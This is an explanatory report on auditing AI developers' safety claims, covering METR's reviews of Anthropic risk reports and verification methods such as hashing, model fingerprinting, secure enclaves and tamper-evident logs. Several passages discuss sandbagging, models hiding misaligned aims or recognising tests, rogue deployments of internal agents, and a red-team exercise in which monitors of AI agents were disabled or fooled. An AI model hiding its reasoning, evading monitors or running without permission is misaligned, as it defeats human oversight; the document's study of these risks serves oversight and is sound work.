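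An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It repeats a sample of the company's evaluations, investigates whether models are sandbagging, checks that the model it examined is the one customers use, and compares release checklists and decision records with the official policy. It could catch a developer that ran five biology tests and published the best two. But it assumes that its samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it, so it could miss a secret system or a false set of records.

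An AAL-3 auditor can examine any system, process or decision, and continuously monitors training, releases and computing use. That should reveal most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, but it might miss schemes that compromise the monitoring equipment or involve collusion between several parties. Brundage and colleagues expect that a very sceptical outsider still wouldn't rely on such an audit when the stakes are very high.

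AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties and assumes that the company will cheat whenever it can. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, run destructive tests on samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who report hidden computing power. Such an audit should detect selective disclosure and even fairly small secret training runs, though a completely new evasion technique could defeat it.

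Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 address deliberate concealment, and neither was feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for developers of advanced AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Their lists of what each level can detect are expert judgements rather than measured detection rates. To measure those rates, someone would have to plant omissions in a developer's records and count how many an auditor found. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, and could benefit from more demand for audits.

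### Accurate findings that mislead

An auditor can be right about the system it examined and still give readers a false idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four kinds:

- *Portfolio blindness.* A developer has many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might correctly find that the main product is well controlled and never see a riskier model elsewhere. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered it.
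- *Configuration drift.* If the auditor tests one configuration and the company then relaxes a filter or adds a tool, the finding may no longer hold.
- *Safe parts, unsafe assembly.* A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm inside software that lets it take a long series of actions. The reverse is also possible, because strong controls can keep a dangerous model's risk low.
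- *Mismatched security.* A company may protect its public service well and its training systems badly. Someone who steals the model's weights can then run it without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

These errors can happen by accident, because auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to see. But a developer could also exploit them by offering its best-behaved product for audit. The auditor's report would be accurate, but the company could quote it as if it applied to everything the company does. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the company as a whole.

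### A wrong answer on a checklist

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to take misaligned actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team had access from August 2025 to the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy.

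METR also sent Anthropic an *assurance checklist* of assumptions on which its conclusions would depend, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for writing out thoughts about deception. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so such a penalty could teach the model to misbehave without writing anything incriminating.

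Anthropic first said that its training had put only negligible pressure on the model's reasoning, a claim on which a safety argument partly rested. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead METR, since the company found the contrary evidence itself. But METR uncovered the problem by asking for more detail rather than by inspecting the training records, so a company that repeated its first answer might not have been caught.

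Anthropic's answers to the checklist remain confidential, and METR couldn't verify all of the information it received. For instance, METR couldn't directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power was used to train Opus 4 than earlier models.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. The two disagreed mainly about whether Opus 4 could hide misaligned aims. METR thought the model might both pursue such aims and recognise tests almost by instinct, without reasoning about either in writing.

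### A survey of 16 employees

METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In one section, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

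Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but it disclosed in the model's system card that five of them had initially given an answer other than "unlikely". The company contacted those five and wrote that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It later told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggests it would be more accurate to say that 15 participants gave the model less than a 50% chance of meeting the threshold and one didn't directly answer.

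The survey's design matters more than the missing answer. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%, so even 16 honest answers of "unlikely" couldn't establish that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting employees give any percentage.

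The survey's title named the safety level in question, and the table with the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this might nudge employees toward reassuring answers. It also worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than in a survey, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Anthropic contacted only the five employees whose answers were alarming, so it would not have found out if any of the other 11 had misunderstood the question and given a reassuring answer by mistake.

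METR also rejected one step in Anthropic's argument, that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate AI research. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, along with months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss METR's finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

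METR published two versions of this review. The original covers Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April 2026. The other assumes that Anthropic will correct its summary of the survey, so it finds no problem with how the company presented its evidence. If METR had published only the second version, readers would not have learned about the miscounted answer from its main findings. The summary in METR (2026) recommends using the original.

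### Redactions and omissions

A reviewer with the unredacted version of a safety report can check what the developer removed from the public version. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which contained five passages that the public couldn't see. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that withholding them was reasonable, although Anthropic could have published some information from one passage with little downside. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR noted that one of those four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive.

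METR could therefore vouch for the redactions, which were all visibly marked in the public text. But selective reporting usually works by omitting information without marking the gap. Anthropic privately told METR several things that were not in the report, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included them. One was that Anthropic's experiments on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can secretly complete a harmful side task, had methodological problems. The model's true performance was probably lower than the published score. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to sabotage work and slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

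Anthropic has also used one of its own models to compare the public and private records. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company published a Claude model's 24-minute review of part of its August 2026 Risk Report. The review called the section candid and largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into training data, which can make a model's test scores misleading. Anthropic had also fully redacted an incident that the review rated among the most informative about the model's alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

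The reviewer was the developer's own model and therefore not independent, a conflict the review disclosed at the start. The review is still useful evidence because it identified material that would have changed a reader's impression. METR found nothing comparable in the five redacted passages in March.

### Interviews, logs and refusals

An auditor can test a company's statements by separately asking its employees the same questions. After METR received Anthropic's answers to the 2025 checklist, it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact those volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it published its review, METR had managed to interview only one employee, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies with the company's answers.

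One interview is a weak check. If one in five employees with relevant knowledge could have contradicted an answer, interviewing one of them at random would miss the problem 80% of the time, and interviewing ten would miss it about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Volunteers are not a random sample, because people who worry about their jobs may be less willing to come forward.

METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who spotted a false one could object. This makes the interviews somewhat less useful, since they depend on finding people who haven't read the answers. An auditor could do the interviews before circulating the answers.

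Employees who know about a problem also need a safe way to report it. METR asked Anthropic whether there had been any whistleblowing about the sabotage report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks. That answer came from the company itself, and the lack of reports could mean either that employees had no concerns or that they were afraid to raise them. A confidential channel straight to the auditor would give better evidence and add to SB 53's protection for employees who go to the Attorney General.

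*Decision records* could show whether staff disagreed about a result before the company published its conclusion. In all three of its reviews, METR had access to drafts or copies of Anthropic's internal reviews, but it doesn't mention minutes of the meetings where the company made its decisions. The Claude model's review in August suggests what such records might contain. It revealed that senior people at Anthropic had argued both for and against raising the company's assessment of the risk.

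To find tests that a developer left out, an auditor would also want *test logs*, and it matters who chooses which ones to hand over. Suppose a developer ran 40 tests and left four bad results out of its safety report. An auditor picks 10 tests at random from a complete log and asks for the results. The chance that it picks none of the four is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

so the auditor has about a 70% chance of finding at least one omission. With 20 random requests, the chance rises to about 95%. But if the developer chooses the 10 tests, or the log doesn't list the four bad ones, the chance may be zero. Tamper-evident logs could help with the second problem.

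A developer may also refuse a request for information. If the auditor then leaves the matter out, the developer loses nothing by refusing. An auditor could instead treat missing evidence as a reason not to accept the claim, without having to prove that the developer is hiding something. The sceptical buyer in Milgrom's model similarly treats silence as bad news. METR came close to this position in its review of the employee survey, where it wrote that without the external evidence about Opus 4.6, it would probably have requested much more information. If Anthropic had not then supplied enough, METR would have rated some of the problems as critical, meaning flaws that make it significantly disagree with the main conclusion.

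### Looking at whole companies

These reviews all dealt with documents that Anthropic wrote. In November 2025, METR (2025) announced a plan to assess each company as a whole, at regular intervals, instead of waiting for a new model or report. It first did so in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models. Some also told METR privately about incidents in which their AI agents had misbehaved.

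This exercise reduced the risk of portfolio blindness, because METR didn't limit itself to models already on sale. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

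In the most thorough check, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems and attacked part of the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher could disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. But if those monitors had also been reading the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attack almost immediately. METR concluded that the attack would be very hard for the models of the time, because those models needed to reason in writing about difficult tasks. This test is much stronger evidence than a company's description of its monitoring, but it covers only the systems the researcher attacked.

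Other findings still depended on trust. METR relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's corrected checklist answer shows that a developer can get a similar matter wrong without meaning to deceive anyone.

METR carried out a second exercise from August to October 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers share evidence about their internal incidents, including whether training might be suppressing signs of worse misalignment, about whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and about how much AI is speeding up the developers' own research.

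### Payment, access and the right to publish

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment from AI companies for its assessments. It also doesn't accept donations from employees of leading AI developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it is unlikely to close if one developer stops cooperating. Brundage and colleagues propose that someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, but only from AAL-3 upward. METR therefore meets their payment rule for much deeper audits than most of those it has performed.

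But METR depends on the companies for free use of their models and for access to unreleased ones. NPR reports that METR acknowledges this encourages "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some people who worked on the evaluation have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. The experiment in Gujarat combined independent payment with random assignment and back-checks. METR has only the independent payment, since developers can decide whether to invite it and can withdraw its access.

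Developers can also weaken a review by allowing too little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release. It reduced the scope of its assessment and then got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio disclosed these limits under the same standard, so readers can at least give its findings less weight. NPR also quotes Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, as saying that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release.

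Control over publication could matter more, because a developer might be able to suppress a finding altogether. Anthropic had some control over each of METR's three reviews:

| METR's review | Anthropic's rights over the text | Changes Anthropic required | Effect of Anthropic's revisions on METR's list of issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Review before publication, informally understood as a check for confidential material | None | Fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 and 3 |
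| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor issue | 6 minor and 2 significant removed |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | None | 1 minor and 1 significant removed, in anticipation of a correction |

A veto could put readers in the situation that Dye modelled, where they can't distinguish a suppressed result from one that never existed. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the 2026 reviews, that it was reviewing the reports. Readers would therefore have known if a review was missing. The veto could still have made METR word its reviews more cautiously. METR says that Anthropic's control existed mainly to protect sensitive information, and that METR wants to limit this control to redactions in future.

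OpenAI has reviewed METR's work before publication too. Sato, who works at METR, listed material that METR cut from a public report after such a review, including details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts from a model's reasoning. Sato said the cuts didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and considered the arrangement reasonable for a report that METR did not intend as formal oversight. The same arrangement would be much less reasonable for an audit that a regulator relied on.

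The shrinking lists of issues show that Anthropic responded to criticism, but most of the revisions in March changed the reasoning in its report and don't show that the company changed a model or its safeguards. A developer that fixes only the text will get a better review without becoming safer. METR had also recommended practical measures, such as monitoring close to 100% of the activity in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, instead of 10%.

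Someone other than the company's managers could choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors, may request an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report. The trust had not requested one when thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* urged it to do so next time. METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's report, but managers would find it harder to limit or cancel a review commissioned by the trust.

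### The pledges of 2026 and the first audit laws

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced what NPR calls the field's first partnership with an embedded outside evaluator. Staff from the consulting firm Accenture will have access similar to an Anthropic employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said he was interested in a similar arrangement.

Access like this could reveal far more than an AAL-1 audit, particularly if the evaluators can follow decisions as the company makes them. But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, a potential conflict of interest similar to the one Arthur Andersen had at Enron. Accenture and Anthropic didn't address this potential conflict in their press releases.

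On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. A company could satisfy that wording by allowing a three-week test of one product or years of unrestricted access, so it is hard to tell from the pledge how much an auditor will be able to find.

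The clearest results since then have come from METR, which was already doing this kind of work before the pledges. It published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November. On 22 October, it reported on a test at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The test was close to what an embedded evaluator might do, but it was brief and dealt with only one kind of safeguard. METR's published work covers only two of the six companies that signed the accord.

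The law had done less by December 2026. NPR reported at the end of September that no existing law required developers to have third-party evaluations or specified how extensive they should be. The EU's AI Act only recommends them, and Illinois's audits don't start until 2028. A registry of auditors such as California's may help a developer find a qualified firm, but it doesn't by itself make the developer hire one.

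Mandatory audits will also need more auditors. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, expects that anyone with enough expertise will probably have come into contact with AI companies' staff during their career.

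## Technical methods for verifying a reported evaluation

An auditor with ties to a developer can still produce convincing evidence if outsiders can check it themselves. Mathematics and specialised hardware now make this possible for a few claims in a safety report. For example, a developer could prove that it wrote its test plan before a certain date, or that a certain program produced its results. These methods differ a lot in what they prove and in how ready they are for use on the largest models.

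### Did the plan come before the result?

An AI developer could register its tests in advance, as drug companies register their trials with the FDA. A useful entry would name the model version, the tests, the number of attempts, the tools and token budget, the main measure, and the score at which the developer would conclude the model had reached a threshold.

The developer may not want to publish the full plan, because it could reveal details of an unreleased model to competitors or describe a sensitive test on pathogens. The developer can instead publish a *cryptographic hash* of the plan. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its string, or to find two files with the same string.

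Registration by hash takes four steps:

1. The developer writes its plan and adds a long random number at the end.
2. It computes the hash and sends it to a public register, which records the date.
3. It runs the tests.
4. It shows the plan and the random number to an auditor, who computes the hash again and compares it with the registered one.

The random number prevents a competitor from identifying the plan by hashing a thousand likely ones and checking for a match.

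Hashing can also protect an answer key. *Hashmarks* proposes a way to test models in sensitive fields without exposing the correct answers. For instance, a tester could publish only the hash of each correct answer and check whether the model's answer has the same hash. This would work for a chemical's name but not for an essay. If a question had only a few possible answers, the correct one would be easy to guess.

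A matching hash proves that the plan existed, word for word, on the date in the register, but a developer could register ten plans and later reveal only the one that suited its results. To prevent this, the register could number the entries and require the developer to reveal all of them by a deadline. A plan could also be so vague that almost any analysis would fit it.

A developer could also run the tests first and then register a plan that it knows will turn out well. An auditor could make this harder by having the questions chosen at random. For example, the plan could name a bank of 1,000 questions, and a public lottery a week later could determine which 100 of them count. Even if the developer has already tried all 1,000, it can't pick the 100 that make the model look safest. But it can still avoid registering a test that it expects to go badly, unless somebody else requires that test.

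### Did the developer test the model it released?

An auditor can hash a model's weights, since they are stored as a file. If the hash of the tested weights matches the hash of the weights on the developer's public servers, the two sets of weights are identical. But the auditor needs access to those servers, and even a harmless change, such as compressing the weights to make the model run faster, produces a different hash.

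Outsiders without such access can still compare the models' answers. Most research on this deals with resellers, which can profit by charging for an expensive model and secretly providing a cheaper one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study by Gao and colleagues, in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights. Some of these deviations may have had innocent causes.

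Language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number from a list, a model tends to pick certain numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use these biases as a fingerprint. They ask a trusted service and a suspect one the same simple multiple-choice questions many times, and count how often each service gives each answer. They then test each question for a difference between the two services and combine the results into a single p-value.

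If the genuine model picks the number 7 about 60% of the time, it should pick 7 between about 23 and 37 times in 50 tries, so a service that picked it only 15 times would stand out. Miao and colleagues use five questions and 250 requests per audit. They tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models and report high detection rates at a significance level of 5%, which means the test should wrongly flag about one in 20 services that match the reference. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in their cost analysis.

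The test can also flag a service that runs the right model with different settings or a different system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. That might be a false alarm for a reseller's customer, but a safety auditor might want to know, because a system prompt can change the results. For example, xAI used a system prompt to reduce Grok 4's dishonesty rate.

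A service could also swap the model in only some of its replies. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this that requires a copy of the genuine model. The auditor sends ordinary requests to the service and uses the copy to calculate how surprising each reply is:

surprise score = (total surprise of the reply − surprise expected from the model) / standard deviation

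An honest service may use settings that make all its replies more surprising, so the auditor first finds the temperature setting that brings the batch's average score closest to zero. Replies from a different model should still stand out after this adjustment. The auditor then counts the replies that score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than a range of legitimate settings would produce.

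The researchers tested this with mixtures in which another model wrote about 10% of the replies. The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests detected a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights are public:

| Substitute | Short replies, fixed settings | Longer replies, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
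| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from a third party | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The 0% didn't improve with 400 requests, and it rose only to 7% when the older model wrote a quarter of the replies.

False alarms were rare in a single audit. Across 26 apparently honest services for two models, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. This excludes ten services that the researchers analysed separately because they compressed the weights heavily, added their own system prompts or ignored the temperature setting. But if a service with a 6.9% rate were audited every month, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year would be 58%, assuming the results were independent. A flag is therefore better used as a reason to request the developer's deployment records than as proof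 of a false report.

A safety auditor would usually need to determine whether a developer tested an early version of a model and released a later one, which is a different problem from the one in the table. If so, every public reply would come from the later version, which would make detection easier. But two versions from the same month of training may differ much less than Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 do, and neither study shows how well its method would distinguish them.

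The auditor would also need a reference it can trust. A reseller's customer can compare the reseller's service with the developer's own, but in a safety audit the developer is under suspicion. An outside evaluator could record the model's fingerprint during pre-release testing and compare it with the public service's fingerprint after release.

Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest service might recognise the audit questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking for a random number 50 times, for example, is fairly conspicuous. The requests in *API-TAIL* look like normal use because they come from real conversations, programming and mathematics, but the method needs a copy of the model, and few auditors have one from a leading company. Cai and colleagues, whose work is described in *One Token Is Enough*, found that harmless variation can make simple comparisons of answers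 fail, so they looked to hardware for proof.

### A test that the developer can't read

An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's usual service has to send the questions to the developer in readable form. The developer could then train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the test results much less informative. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that, by its account, found strong evidence of leaked test questions for roughly half of 31 models. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but developers rarely hand over weights, which are very expensive to produce. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights so that it could keep a test secret.

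On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced a pilot in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The pilot kept AVERI's questions hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from AVERI. The questions came from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, and the non-profit OpenMined provided the software, PySyft.

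#### The enclave and its attestation

The test ran in a *secure enclave*, a part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. If the cloud company that owns the machine copied the enclave's memory, it would get only encrypted data.

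To check what software is running inside the enclave, the two sides also need *attestation*, cryptographic evidence from hardware that a stated program ran on stated inputs. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip for signing messages, and publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, and the chip signs the list of hashes. Each user sends the enclave a new random number to include in the signed report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

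A list of hashes is useful only if users know what software it should correspond to. Ideally, they build the software themselves from the public source code and check that they get the same hashes. They send their data only if all the hashes match.

#### From approval to grading

Trask and colleagues describe a procedure with seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator prepares its questions and testing code.
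2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
3. Both ask the enclave for its attestation and check it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a dummy model or a dummy test for the other to work with.
5. Each sends its real code and secret files to the enclave through an encrypted connection.
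6. Each reviews the other's code and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they agreed on.

Code can contain trade secrets too, so both sides may black out parts of it in step 6. The hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list that can't send data out of the enclave, such as adding two arrays of numbers. A separate OpenMined tool, syft-restrict, checks this when each side submits its code. In principle, an evaluator can therefore approve hidden code and know that it won't leak the evaluator's questions.

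In the pilot, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers, and had its own staff grade them. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed before. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on the same model, using its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

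#### Results and costs

MINT Research's summary of AVERI's report by Carly Tryens says that AVERI gave Google a confidential assessment with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers. The pilot is good evidence that such a test is feasible, but nobody published a safety score, so the public cannot learn from it whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is safe.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing required at less than 5%, citing NVIDIA's measurements of its own chips. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing, but don't estimate the total money or staff time needed. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

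The technology has advanced since 2024, when OpenMined tried an earlier version with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes that trial, which used GPT-2, an open-source OpenAI model from 2019, as a stand-in for Anthropic's models. The test consisted of five rows of a public biology dataset, and MINT Research reports that the transfer and computation took 71 seconds.

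Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a commercial product, but it is small enough to run on a single chip, and Google released it more than a year before the pilot. The largest models need many machines. Trask and colleagues' next goal is to run the method on groups of enclaves with encrypted connections between them.

#### What AVERI still had to trust

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind says that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". But according to the technical report, which Google staff co-wrote, AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or restrict it to the approved list, because Google's model relied on some proprietary code that would have taken too much engineering work to replace. AVERI knowingly accepted this, so it had to trust that the remaining code wouldn't leak its prompts.

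AVERI also had to trust Google's cloud service. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they can't build an identical copy because the build uses Google's private signing keys. A Google service also signed and verified the attestation report.

An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude against them. It is reasonable to assume they won't if the cloud company has no interest in the result, but in the pilot, AVERI was testing Google's model on Google's own cloud. Nothing suggests that Google abused its position, and a neutral host could remove much of the problem. The 2024 trial, for example, ran on Microsoft's cloud.

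Any enclave also requires trust in the chip manufacturers, which were Intel and NVIDIA in the pilot. Outsiders can't inspect the lowest layers of a processor's software, and a leak of the chips' secret keys would make the attestation worthless.

The seven steps also don't check that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use. A developer could load an especially cautious version of its model, and the enclave would test that version correctly. To catch this, an evaluator could hide fingerprint questions among its prompts and send the same questions to the public service.

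Enclaves could also let auditors examine more than a model's answers. Tinfoil (2026), a company that provides enclaves, has worked with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on a design that would let the auditor record and alter a model's internal activity during a test. This might help the auditor find hidden abilities. But Tinfoil is describing its own product, and it presents a design, which is weaker evidence than a completed test.

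### Are any runs missing?

A developer can run several tests and report only the best result, and that result can still pass verification. Trask and colleagues cite a study reporting that a leading AI company privately tested 27 versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the best one. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4.

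One remedy is a *tamper-evident log*, a list of test runs in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. If entry 212 records an alarming score in biology and the developer later changes it, the entry's hash will no longer match the copy in entry 213. To hide the change, the developer would have to rewrite entry 213 and every entry after it. If the developer had been sending the latest hash to an auditor every evening, the auditor would notice that the rewritten log doesn't match the hashes it had received.

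The log doesn't show whether an entry was true when the developer wrote it. The auditor can pick entries at random and check them against the stored model. Suppose the developer altered 5% of the entries in a long log. Each random check then has a 95% chance of missing the alterations, so the probability that 50 checks find at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Alterations are harder to catch when they affect fewer entries. If the developer altered 1% of the entries, 50 random checks have a 39% chance of finding one, and the auditor needs 299 for a 95% chance. If it altered one entry out of 2,000, 50 checks have a 2.5% chance of finding it. A developer may need to alter only one entry to keep a model below a threshold, so an auditor should check every run that the safety report relies on and randomly sample the rest.

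These figures assume that the auditor recognises an altered entry when it checks one. Asking the model for a new answer may not reveal the alteration, because a model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. The auditor could instead use the scoring method in *API-TAIL* to calculate how likely the model was to have written the recorded answer. This calculation gives the same result each time. It would expose an answer from a very different model, but probably not a genuine answer that the developer had picked from several attempts.

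Sampling the log cannot reveal a run that the developer never logged. An auditor can look for such runs by *accounting for computing power*, which means comparing the work the developer's chips could have done with the work recorded in the log. Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips, which can provide 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days, but the log records only 700,000. The missing 20,000 could be idle time, crashed programs or an undisclosed training run.

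This method is much better at finding large training runs than small tests. If a biology test takes 50 chip-hours, three unreported tests use about 0.02% of the month's capacity, far less than most computers sit idle. The developer could also run the tests on rented machines that the auditor doesn't know about. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a developer allocates its computing power, but a tamper-evident record of all computing is part of AAL-4, the audit level furthest from being ready.

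An outside evaluator can detect unreported runs of its own tests by keeping the questions secret. In the double-blind procedure, the evaluator must approve every run, so it knows how many times the developer has taken the test. If it published that number, readers would know that a result existed even if the developer withheld the score. In the disclosure models, readers who know that a result exists treat silence about it as a bad sign. The evaluator could not count runs of tests that the developer designed itself.

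### Zero-knowledge proofs and automated auditors

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret data it uses. A developer could publish the hash of its weights and then prove that the model with this hash gave specific answers to a set of questions. Readers wouldn't need to see the weights or trust a chip manufacturer. They could also ask for such a proof from the public service, to check that it uses the same weights.

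The main obstacle is the size of the models, because producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. The 2024 paper "zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" reports that its system could prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Leading models can have more than a trillion parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, one proof for a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours, and a safety test can require thousands of answers. Newer systems may well be faster, but enclaves are more practical for now.

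*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggests using a trusted AI model for private tasks that are currently infeasible with cryptography. *Auditor in a box* applies a similar idea to AI companies by having an open-source language model, run inside an enclave, repeatedly check a company's internal practices. Such a model could compare a developer's complete test records with the developer's safety report and publish only whether it found serious omissions. Attestation would prove which model checked the records, but not that it interpreted them correctly or that the developer supplied all of them.

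### A verified test can still be a bad test

Cryptography can prove that a developer ran a test as stated, but not that the test was a good one. Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. It registers a test of 20 questions from a school biology textbook, publishes its hash, runs the test in an enclave, logs every run and obtains a zero-knowledge proof of the score. All of this evidence is genuine, but none of it shows whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

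Judging whether a test is adequate requires people who understand the danger it tests for. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the ones the company picked. Auditors could do this as easily inside an enclave as outside it, so enclaves and auditor-set criteria work well together.

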